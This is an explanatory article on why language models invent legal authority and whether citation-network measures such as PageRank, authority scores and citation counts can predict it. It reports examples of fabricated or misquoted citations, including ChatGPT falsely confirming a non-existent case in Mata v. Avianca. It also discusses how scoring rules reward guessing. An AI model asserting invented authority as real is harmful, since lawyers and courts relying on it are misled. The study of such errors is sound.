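# Predicting where language models invent legal authority from the structure of citation networks

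## Courts, citations and invented authority

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, or cite real cases for things those cases never held. These errors are especially damaging in law because lawyers argue from earlier decisions. The briefs that parties file with a court must cite cases and statutes, which lawyers call authorities, and a judge may rely on them to decide the dispute.

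Court opinions cite one another, forming a network in which some cases are famous and a great many are obscure. Language models may make errors mainly on the obscure cases. If so, a case's place in the network could warn of a likely error before anyone checks the answer.

### Precedent and the rank of courts

A precedent is an earlier court decision that guides or binds a later court on the same legal question. In *Which Court Is Binding?*, a handout for Georgetown law students, Wayne (2025) describes the United States as a common law country, where judges give weight to earlier decisions. This practice is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". Wayne says, in a rather simplified account, that judges in civil law countries decide each case afresh.

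Only some precedents are binding. A court must follow the decisions of a higher court whose territory covers it. It normally follows its own earlier decisions too, though it can overturn them. Other precedents are persuasive, so a judge may adopt their reasoning or ignore it.

The federal courts have three levels. The 94 district courts, at the lowest level, hold trials. The next level consists of 12 regional courts of appeals, known as circuits, and the specialised Federal Circuit, which hears patent and trademark appeals. The Supreme Court is at the top. District courts must follow the court of appeals for their own circuit, so a federal trial judge in North Carolina must follow the Fourth Circuit, while one in Ohio must follow the Sixth and may consider a Fourth Circuit opinion but need not follow it. A district court's decision binds no other court.

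Each state also has its own court hierarchy, which federal district and circuit decisions do not bind. Courts with the same name can rank differently from state to state. The Court of Appeals is the highest court in New York but an intermediate one in Virginia.

The force of a case depends on its court level (the court's place in the hierarchy) and its jurisdiction (the place or legal system whose law applies). Both probably affect how well known a case becomes. A Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every court in the country, while later judges don't have to cite most trial court opinions.

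### How to read a citation

In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a Florida prisoner under sentence of death argued that his lawyer had done too little at the sentencing hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who makes this complaint must show both that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness and that there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The prisoner failed to show either.

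Lawyers cite the case as *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984). The main part, 466 U.S. 668, is the reporter citation. A reporter is a series of books that collects court opinions, and "U.S." stands for *United States Reports*, so the opinion begins on page 668 of volume 466. The year of decision follows in parentheses. To direct the reader to the two-part test, which occupies pages 687 to 696, a lawyer gives a specific page number, known as a pincite, as in 466 U.S. at 687.

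The abbreviation also shows the court level. The tables in Dingledy's *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (2024), compiled for the William & Mary law library, list "U.S." for the Supreme Court, "F.2d" and "F.3d" (the *Federal Reporter*) for the courts of appeals, and "F. Supp." (the *Federal Supplement*) for the district courts. Regional series cover the state appellate courts.

The opinions in Washington's own dispute appear in several of these books. The Florida Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *Washington v. State*, 362 So. 2d 658, and rejected his complaint about his lawyer in a second *Washington v. State*, 397 So. 2d 285. A federal appeals court then ruled partly in his favour at 693 F.2d 1243, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling at 466 U.S. 668. Two of these four opinions have the same name and only the last is famous, so anyone who remembers the name but not the numbers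 can easily find the wrong decision.

### How a model produces a citation

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function that maps a prompt to a response. The model builds the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁], and picks from that distribution. It learns these probabilities from an enormous body of text. After "*Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S.", the number 668 is a very likely continuation, presumably because the training text repeats that string so often. After the name of a rarely cited trial court opinion, no particular number stands out, but the format is still predictable: a volume, an abbreviation, a page and a year. The model therefore produces something that looks like a citation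 whether or not any case appears at that page, because it doesn't look the case up. In most of their tests, Dahl and colleagues set the models to always return their most likely response, and the models still hallucinated.

This describes closed-book answering, in which a model works only from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches a database and gives the results to the model before it answers. The non-profit Free Law Project, which runs the free case database CourtListener, offers a connector that does this. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that an AI assistant with the connector "looks up real cases instead of guessing".

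Retrieval does not remove the problem. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave models the full text of a New York Court of Appeals opinion and a one-line claim, then asked whether the opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. Models still marked some unsupported claims as supported, and they had more trouble detecting missing support than contradictions. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues further failures in systems that run their own searches, such as calling the wrong tool or misreading a retrieved passage.

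The effect of a case's obscurity depends heavily on whether the model answers closed-book or with retrieval. Obscurity is likely to hurt accuracy most in closed-book answering, where the training text is the model's only source on a case. With retrieval, much depends instead on whether the database holds the case and whether the model reads it correctly.

### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors into five kinds, based on real court filings.

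| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No real case corresponds to it | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case |
| Mismatched case name | The name and the reporter citation belong to different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* at 2019 WL 1396975, a number in the commercial database Westlaw that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
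| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the point | 830 F.3d at 511, where the correct page is 514 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the case | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, 501 U.S. 32 (1991), on the power of courts "to police themselves"; the quotation is not in the opinion |
| Misrepresented holding | The case exists but does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, for what a plaintiff must prove about the exact words of a defamatory statement; the opinion does not discuss the matter |

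The researchers made the wrong-page example by altering a correct citation. The other four examples come from filings. A single citation can contain several of these errors.

Citation errors differ a good deal in how hard they are to catch. A free lookup will usually expose a mismatched name, but somebody has to read the case to catch a misrepresented holding. People also make some of these mistakes, so a wrong digit in a page number is weak evidence that a model wrote the sentence. Liu and colleagues ran checking software over appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and found more than ten citation typos by human authors.

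The taxonomy also helps separate two terms that writers often confuse. *Hallucination* covers any statement by a model that conflicts with the legal facts, including a false statement about a real case. *Fabrication* is narrower and covers only cited authority that does not exist as cited, such as non-existent citations and mismatched names. A model's claim that *Strickland* requires only proof of bad lawyering, and not proof that it affected the result, is a hallucination but not a fabrication. Zhou and colleagues make much the same distinction between "source fabrication" and the misapplication of a real source.

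Researchers count different errors as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues had models draft legal documents and counted a citation as hallucinated only if no such case existed or the case name did not match the citation number, so their count excludes real cases cited for points they do not support. Dahl and colleagues mostly gave models the names of real cases and asked who wrote the opinion, which court decided it or what it held. They counted wrong answers as hallucinations, though these usually involved no fake case. The two studies' hallucination rates are therefore not directly comparable.

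### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became widely known through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT because his firm's research service gave it only limited access to federal cases. He asked for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and then asked for more. In March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document and filed it with the court.

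Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases. When the judge ordered copies, the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz asked the chatbot whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that six of the submitted decisions were invented and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He found bad faith largely because of what they did after others had questioned the cases. Hicks reports a count of more than 2,000 court decisions since then involving fabricated material.

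In his order, Castel also examined the fake *Varghese* opinion. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, points to a page inside a real and unrelated opinion, *J.D. v. Azar*. The fake opinion cited other cases, and Castel checked twelve of them. Six did not exist as cited, and all six were attributed to courts below the Supreme Court. The other six had correct names and numbers but did not contain the quoted words or support the point, and three of those were Supreme Court decisions. Twelve citations from one document cannot establish a pattern, but they show that fabrication and misstatement can occur in the same text.

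Two of the fakes look like altered versions of real citations. The Supreme Court case *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, but the chatbot put it at 516 F.3d 1237. The bankruptcy case *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but the chatbot put it at 330 B.R. 466. In both, the name and volume number are right, but the reporter and page number are wrong. A process that continues text plausibly could be expected to make roughly this kind of error, although coincidence is hard to rule out with only two examples.

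### The question as testable claims

The idea that models fail on obscure law becomes useful only when someone could show it to be false. Dahl and colleagues examined hallucination by court, place, prominence and age, and their comparisons suggest four claims:

1. Error rises as citation count falls. The citation count of a case is the number of later opinions that cite it.
2. Error rises as court level falls, from the Supreme Court through the appeals courts to the trial courts.
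3. Error is higher for less prominent jurisdictions, at the same court level.
4. Error is higher for very old and very new cases than for those in between.

The relationship in the last claim is U-shaped, so a study that fits a straight line through case age could miss it.

A case's citation count depends partly on its court and its age. Supreme Court cases tend to attract more citations than trial court cases, and a decision from last month has had little time to attract any. A model might therefore do badly on trial court opinions only because they are rarely cited, in which case knowing the court level would not improve a prediction that already used citation count. Court level might also matter in its own right. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to compare cases that differ in one respect and match in the others, such as a heavily cited and a rarely cited opinion from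 the same district court and decade.

A real case has a citation count, a court and a date, but *Varghese*, which ChatGPT invented, had no place in the citation network, so there was nothing to look up that could have predicted it. For invented cases, the predictor has to use information about the court or area of law the user asked about, or about the real cases that a correct answer would have cited. Sometimes there may be no such cases. Avianca's lawyers argued that Mata had cited no existing authority for his bankruptcy theory. If none existed, ChatGPT was inventing cases when Schwartz asked for examples, not garbling an obscure precedent, and there were no relevant citation counts from which to predict this.

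## How judicial citations are distributed and measured

To test whether models fail on obscure cases, researchers need a numerical measure of obscurity, and they can derive several from citation records. In a citation network, each case is a node, and each citation is a link from the citing case to the cited one. A court can normally cite only cases that already exist, so nearly all links point to earlier cases.

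### Citation counts and PageRank

Let aᵢⱼ equal 1 if case i cites case j, and 0 otherwise. The in-degree of case i, which is its citation count, is

in-degree(i) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ

The out-degree, out(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, is the number of cases that i cites. *Network Analysis and the Law* (Fowler, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates in-degree and out-degree with five Supreme Court decisions on abortion. Four of them cite the fifth, *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which cites none of the others, so within this group *Roe* has an in-degree of 4 and an out-degree of 0. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the latest of the five, has an in-degree of 0 and an out-degree of 4.

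In-degree gives a citation in a landmark opinion the same weight as one in an opinion that everybody has forgotten. PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, weights each citation by the score of the case that makes it:

PR(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ PR(j)/out(j)

The sum runs over the cases j that cite i. Each citing case divides its score equally among all the cases it cites, and every case gets 0.15 even if no case cites it.

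Suppose U and V cite R, R and T cite Y, and W and Z cite X, with no other citations. Every citing case cites exactly one other case, so out(j) is always 1.

| Case | Cited by | Calculation | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, V, T, W, Z | none | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| R | U, V | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.405 |
| X | W, Z | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.405 |
| Y | R, T | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.405 + 0.15) | 0.622 |

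X and Y have two citations each, but Y's score is about 50% higher because one of its citations comes from R, which has two citations of its own. If R cited ten cases instead of one, Y would receive only a tenth of R's score and would fall to 0.312, below X.

The Caselaw Access Project, Harvard Law School's digitised collection of published American decisions, distributes a citation graph, and its case records include a raw PageRank score and a percentile, so researchers do not have to compute PageRank for American law themselves. Dahl and colleagues compare hallucination rates across such percentiles. The percentiles are of little use at the very bottom of the scale, since all uncited cases have the same PageRank.

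### Hubs and authorities

An older measure, eigenvector centrality, makes a case's score proportional to the sum of the scores of the cases that cite it, without PageRank's constant of 0.15. Leicht, Clarkson and colleagues (2007), in *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks*, point out that this fails on a network whose citations only run back in time. No case has yet cited the newest one, so its score is zero. It adds nothing to the scores of the cases it cites, and working back through the network in this way gives every case a score of zero.

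The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg's method avoids the problem by giving each case two scores. A case has a high authority score (x) if good hubs cite it, and a high hub score (y) if it cites good authorities:

λxᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼᵢyⱼ  and  λyᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

A computer starts with equal scores, applies the two equations in turn, rescales the results so that their squares sum to 1, and repeats until the scores settle. The constant λ makes both equations hold at once. In the abortion example, λ is 2.88, and the hub scores of the four cases that cite *Roe* are 0.23, 0.43, 0.58 and 0.66. Their sum, 1.90, divided by 2.88 gives *Roe* an authority score of 0.66, the highest of the five cases.

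Authority scores and PageRank can rank cases differently. In the example with X and Y, Kleinberg's method gives the two cases equal authority scores. R's two citations raise R's authority score but not its hub score, and only the hub score counts toward Y's authority score. A case's PageRank rises when well-cited cases cite it, whereas its authority score rises when later opinions cite it alongside other strong authorities.

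Fowler and colleagues tested which measure best predicts future citations by the Supreme Court. They converted authority scores to percentiles and found that an increase of one standard deviation raised a case's chance of citation in a given year by 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for the same increase in the plain citation count. In the federal courts of appeals, however, the plain count had the larger effect.

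### A few famous cases and a great many obscure ones

The main networks differ in which cases they include and whose citations they count. Fowler and colleagues used Shepard's, a commercial citation index, to count citations to the Supreme Court's majority opinions from its later majority opinions. Fowler and Jeon (2008), in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, instead searched the text of the *United States Reports* for citations. Their set is larger partly because it keeps some short unsigned opinions that the earlier study left out. It also starts in 1754, before the Court existed, because the first volume of the series contains Pennsylvania cases.

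Two other studies go beyond the Supreme Court. For *The Web of Law* (Smith 2005), LexisNexis counted citations to almost every case in the Shepard's database. *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts* (Chang and Miller 2024) followed one year's decisions for about fifteen years.

| Study | Cases | Citations counted | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues | 26,681 Supreme Court majority opinions, 1791–2005 | From the Supreme Court | Mean 9.1, median 5, maximum 355 |
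| Fowler and Jeon | 30,288 opinions in the *United States Reports*, 1754–2002 | 220,500, from the same volumes | Mean about 7.3 |
| Leicht and colleagues | Supreme Court opinions since 1789 | From the Supreme Court | About 10% with no citations |
| Smith | Nearly 4 million federal and state cases | From federal and state courts | About 400,000 with no citation from another case; maximum about 17,000 |
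| Chang and Miller | 7,197 state supreme court decisions from 2003 | 259,627, from federal and state courts up to September 2018 | 696 with no citations |

All of these distributions are skewed. In Fowler and colleagues' data, a quarter of the opinions have two citations or fewer, and the mean is nearly twice the median because a few cases have so many. A random sample of American cases will therefore consist mostly of obscure ones, but a list of cases a law student can name will contain hardly any.

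A case's citation count depends heavily on which courts' citations are included. The most cited case in Smith's data, with about 17,000 citations, is *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, a Supreme Court decision on when a judge may decide a lawsuit without a trial. No case has more than 355 citations in the network of Fowler and colleagues, which includes only citations by the Supreme Court. Nearly all of *Liberty Lobby*'s citations must therefore have come from lower courts, and a study restricted to the Supreme Court's own citations would badly understate how often the case appears in legal text.

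Smith explains the skew with a model by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. In the model, the network grows as courts decide new cases, and a new opinion is more likely to cite a case that already has many citations. This "preferential attachment" produces a power law, in which the number of cases with k citations is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power. Smith adds that some cases attract citations faster than their citation count would predict, perhaps because the reasoning is better, and he calls this tendency "fitness".

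The evidence for an exact power law is rather weak. Smith's fitted line accounts for about 83% of the variation (R² = 0.832), and the real curve bends away from it among rarely cited cases. Smith is more careful in his published abstract, where he describes the network as "scale-free, or similar". The blog Computational Legal Studies, discussing similar patterns in continental European jurisdictions, recommends a formal statistical test to tell a true power law from other skewed distributions. The exact curve probably matters little for predicting hallucination, as long as citation counts separate obscure cases from famous ones.

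Two much stronger claims about concentration are harder to accept. beSpacific's *Study Reveals Extremely Limited Scope of Legal Citations* quotes an early abstract in which Smith states that the 1,000 most cited cases receive about 80% of all citations, and that the top 2% of Supreme Court cases receive 96% of citations to that court's cases. Neither figure appears in Smith's January 2005 draft or in the abstract of the published article, where he writes only that authority is "concentrated in a small number of cases".

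Both figures also fit badly with other data. If each of the top 1,000 cases had as many citations as *Liberty Lobby*, they would have 17 million in total. If that were 80% of all citations, the four million cases would average only about five each, and the real average would have to be lower because the other 999 cases have fewer citations than *Liberty Lobby*. The state supreme court decisions that Chang and Miller followed averaged 36 citations each within about fifteen years. This comparison is loose, because state supreme courts are surely cited more than most courts, but the gap is large.

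The 96% figure can't be right for the Supreme Court's citations to its own opinions. In the data of Fowler and colleagues, a quarter of the opinions have at least 11 citations, half have at least 5 and three quarters have at least 2. Even if every opinion outside the top 2% had only the minimum for its quarter, those opinions would hold 47% of all citations, leaving at most 53% for the top 2%. Smith may have included citations from lower courts, which could be more concentrated.

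### How precedents fade

Courts prefer recent cases. Chang and Miller collected 114,777 citations that state supreme courts made in 2003 and another 102,555 from 2019, and counted how many went to cases of each age. The numbers closely follow an exponential curve:

Nₜ = N₁ × ρ^(t−1)

Here Nₜ is the number of citations to cases decided t years earlier, and ρ is the share that remains with each further year of age. If ρ is 0.79, citations halve about every three years. Small differences in ρ compound, so after twenty years 100 citations fall to about 36 if ρ is 0.95 and to about 12 if ρ is 0.90.

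Chang and Miller tested whether recent cases are cited more simply because courts now publish more opinions. They divided the citations to each year's cases by the number of opinions from that year. The curve then fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.966 for 2003 and 0.982 for 2019.

In their forward-looking data, about 60% of the 2003 decisions were first cited within a year and about 80% within three years. A case with no citation after seven years was very unlikely ever to be cited.

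How quickly citations to a precedent decline depends on the court that issued it. Chang and Miller report earlier estimates by William Landes and Richard Posner, who studied opinions of the federal courts of appeals from 1974 and 1975. The citation rate halved after 18.5 years for U.S. Supreme Court precedents and after 8.8 years for other precedents. Chang and Miller's own regression examines citations by state supreme courts, adjusting for the subject of the dispute and other factors. Compared with the cases these courts cited from their own state, the U.S. Supreme Court cases they cited were about 45% older, and the cases from other states' lower courts were about 14% younger. Chang and Miller suggest that state judges cite these lower-court cases, which are weak precedents, only when they are recent and have similar facts.

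The age of the cases that courts cite also varies by area of law. Compared with constitutional disputes, courts cited cases about 25% older in disputes over trusts and estates and about 27% younger in death penalty cases. An old opinion on wills may therefore still be in regular use when a criminal opinion of the same age is not.

Jurisdiction affects citation counts partly through size. Judges have good reason to cite the courts that bind them, so a decision from a state with many later opinions has more chances to be cited than an equally respected one from a small state. A raw count reflects both respect and jurisdiction size, so a fair comparison between jurisdictions would have to adjust for the number of opinions that could have cited each decision.

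Authority scores rise and fall more slowly than yearly citations. Fowler and Jeon recalculated the whole Supreme Court network for each year and found that the average case's authority score peaked 25 to 27 years after the decision. This fits the rapid fall in yearly citations, because the score draws on all citations up to that year. Thirty years after the peak, cases on experts' lists of important decisions had lost 53% of their score on average, and other cases had lost 69%.

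The highest-ranked cases can change abruptly. Leicht and colleagues tracked the average age of the ten cases with the highest authority scores. It mostly rises year by year, as it would if the same ten cases stayed on top, but drops suddenly around 1900, 1940 and 1970, when younger cases replace them. Two other methods, one grouping cases by when later opinions cited them and the other by the citations between cases, both show a sharp break around 1937, when the Court stopped striking down much of the government's economic regulation.

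Models are said to do worst on very old and very new cases. Citation counts alone could explain this pattern, without any separate effect of age. Very new cases have few citations, and Fowler and Jeon found that the Court's earliest cases, which date from before citing precedent became common in the nineteenth century, also have few. This explanation is less certain for old cases, because Fowler and colleagues, using a slightly different set of opinions, describe the average number of citations per case as fairly constant over time.

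### Importance and exposure

Scholars disagree about whether centrality measures the importance of a case. Fowler and Jeon argue that it does, comparing their scores with experts' lists of important cases. All ten cases with the highest authority scores appear on at least one list. One of them, the free speech case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), was missing from the 1979 edition of a standard guide to the Court, although it already ranked in the top ten based on citations up to then. The editors had added it by the 1997 edition.

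The same rankings also give sceptics some evidence. *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), on religious freedom, ranks first with a score of 0.19. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which declared segregated schools unconstitutional and is among the most famous decisions in American history, scores 0.07. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the source of the warning that American police read to suspects, scores 0.06. *Brown* and *Miranda* are both in the top 1% of all cases, but their scores are low for their fame.

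Fowler and Jeon attribute *Brown*'s low score to the decision not setting out a legal rule for later cases. A decision can have great symbolic importance and still give judges little to cite. *Roe*, which did set out such a rule, had more than twice the score ten years after it was decided that *Brown* had at the same age.

The ranking also depends on which areas of law the Court is dealing with at the time. Most of the top twenty cases in 2005 concerned the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion. In 1955, according to Fowler and colleagues, nineteen of the top twenty concerned Congress's power over commerce. Kleinberg's method favours large groups of cases that cite the same authorities, so a leading case in a less active field can score poorly.

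Smith doubts that PageRank suits legal research. A case with 500 citations but none from the last forty years is probably less useful to a lawyer than one with fifty from the last two years, and may even have been overruled. He proposes giving less weight to old citations and more to those from higher courts, and letting users favour their own jurisdiction. He also warns against calling *Liberty Lobby* the most important case in American law merely because it has the most citations, since these reflect how often federal courts apply its rule. The Dutch researcher Marc van Opijnen, in *Citation Analysis and Beyond* (2012), likewise looked for indicators of a case's importance besides citations.

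Most of these objections matter less if the aim is to predict hallucination, because the prediction depends on how often a case appeared in the model's training text rather than on its importance to lawyers. Every opinion that applies *Liberty Lobby* is likely to repeat its name and its reporter citation, 477 U.S. 242, however routine the dispute. Old citations and citations that criticise a case also add to the number of times it appears. Fowler and Jeon found that the average authority score of overruled cases did not fall immediately, partly because courts kept citing them. A model could therefore produce an accurate citation to a case that is no longer good law.

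For this purpose the plain citation count may be a better measure than PageRank. PageRank gives extra weight to a citation from a famous opinion, but in a collection that contains each opinion once, that citation adds no more text than one from an obscure opinion. However, websites and textbooks reprint famous opinions many times, which would favour PageRank. Only a test against actual model errors, or against counts from the training text, can show which measure is better.

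Court opinions are only part of what a model reads. News reports, encyclopedias, student notes and law firm websites also discuss cases, but citation counts don't include them. In *Citation Analysis of Canadian Case Law* (2013), Neale found that a case's centrality predicted how often people viewed it on CanLII, a free online database of Canadian law. Judges' citations therefore carry some information about attention outside the courtroom. People probably write more about the cases they look up, so citations probably also give some indication of how much a model has read about a case in these other sources.

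The evidence is still indirect, because a page view adds no text to the web and many CanLII users are presumably lawyers looking for cases to cite. Symbolic cases are the most likely exceptions, because far more people write about *Brown* than its authority score suggests. Many of these writers will use only the case's name, so a model could learn what *Brown* decided from newspapers and textbooks but depend on legal writing for its citation, 347 U.S. 483.

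### When decisions cite statutes

In civil law countries, the main authority is usually a code or statute, so a citation network may link court decisions to the provisions they apply. Such a network has two kinds of node, and every link runs from a decision to a provision. Researchers have built a graph of Ukrainian law that can also be used to verify citations. Civil law and common law differ in degree here, because continental courts also cite earlier decisions.

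In a network with only decision-to-statute links, the in-degree of a provision is the number of decisions that cite it, but the decisions themselves have no incoming links at all. Every decision then has a PageRank of 0.15, and the formula for a provision reduces to

PR(provision) = 0.15 + 0.1275 × Σ 1/out(j)

This measure is essentially a citation count that gives less weight to decisions citing many provisions. It might help predict errors about statutes because it distinguishes heavily used articles of the civil code from neglected ones. A study of invented court decisions would need case-to-case links or another measure, such as page views, because this one cannot distinguish well-known decisions from obscure ones.

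Citation counts are harder to interpret for statutes than for published opinions, because legislatures amend and renumber provisions while the text of an opinion normally stays the same. Most citations to a heavily cited provision may therefore refer to an earlier version, and a model trained on many mentions of it could still state a rule that the legislature has since replaced.

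## Why rare facts are invented, and tests outside law

Citation counts can predict hallucination only if models make more errors about things that appear rarely in their training text. Researchers have proved mathematically that models must make some errors about one kind of fact, and the proof ties the error rate to the share of those facts that appear only once. Other studies have measured the effect of rarity directly, using trivia questions, encyclopedia articles and scientific references.

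### The singleton bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. What a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, but 572 < 120523 is not, because it follows from a rule.

Their argument starts with Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only member of their species on the list. The next bird then has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not on the list. This is because if one bird is removed from the list at random, there is a 20% chance that its species does not appear among the other 99. Likewise, if 20% of the factual statements in a body of text occur only once, about 20% of future statements will not be in that text.

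A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and pushes it toward calibration. In this example, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. The training text doesn't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

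With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

MF, the "monofact" rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the documents are true. It also assumes that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, although Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions without this assumption. They construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate does not exceed MF, so no general bound can be much higher.

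Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their setting, each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers. The training data contain N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one example gives its answer, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. For any training method, with at least 99% probability,

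err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the probability of a wrong answer when questions arrive as often as they do in the training data, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training data assign to the answers the model gives a probability above 1/min|E_c|.

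Birthdays are one example, and each has 364 wrong answers. Suppose there are 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration. The second term is then 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so the model must give wrong answers at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7%.

The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Given an even mixture of real statements and random falsehoods, this classifier accepts those to which the model assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For facts that never appeared in training, the classifier can do little better than chance, so the model will nearly always be wrong if it answers.

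The bound uses singletons to estimate how much is missing from the training data, so a model could memorise every singleton and still satisfy the theorem. The singleton rate is a share of all mentions, which can differ greatly from the share of distinct facts. If a text mentions one case six times, another twice and two more once each, half of the cases are singletons but the singleton rate is 2/10.

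### Why models guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of naming the right page for a case scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining and the tenth gives partial credit.

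They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

This part of their argument rests on the scoring rules alone. An experiment would have to vary rarity and the incentive to guess separately to measure how much each contributes to a real model's error.

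Neither part of the theory makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", makes no errors. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Training after the first stage can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models so that they put more probability on facts they had learned well.

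The singleton bound also gives no error rate for a system that can look up a case missing from its training text. But a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards such a system for guessing when its search finds nothing.

### Citation count as a proxy for training frequency

For published case law, the singleton bound is probably low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases have no citations from other cases, about the share that Smith found in American law. If the training text contains the reporter citation of each uncited case once and that of every other case ten times, it contains 9,100 reporter citations. Only 100 of them are singletons, so the singleton rate is 1.1%.

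Kalai and Vempala reach a similar conclusion about scientific references. Academics want readers, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on university web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many details.

An uncited case is like an uncited paper in some ways. Its reporter citation may appear only at the head of the opinion itself, but several websites may have copies of that opinion. Developers try to remove duplicates from training text, so the text may include one copy or several, and some opinions may be missing. So two cases with a citation count of zero can differ in how often their reporter citations appear in the training text. A later opinion may also print a case's citation once or a dozen times, and citation counts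 don't reflect the difference.

The bound applies more strongly to decisions that are missing from the training text, such as recent rulings and opinions available only in commercial databases. Even for these, a reporter citation is partly predictable. Publishers number volumes in order, so the court and year narrow down the series and volume, but almost nothing about a case indicates its page number.

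The theorem leaves most of the problem unexplained, because most published cases probably appear in training text more than once. It separates facts that appear in the training text from facts that don't, but it doesn't explain why a model would do worse on a fact that appears ten times than on one that appears a thousand times. The evidence that models do worse on the rarer fact comes from experiments.

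### Early tests of rarity

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents increased from 10 to 10,000.

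Models' lower accuracy on rare questions does not seem to be due to those questions being harder, because people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also removed all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the training text, and trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that having more relevant documents in the training text makes a model more accurate.

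They also found that the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. For a reporter citation, then, the count that matters is probably the number of documents that print the case name together with the volume and page. Courts usually print all three when they cite a case, while newspaper articles about a famous case such as *Brown* usually don't.

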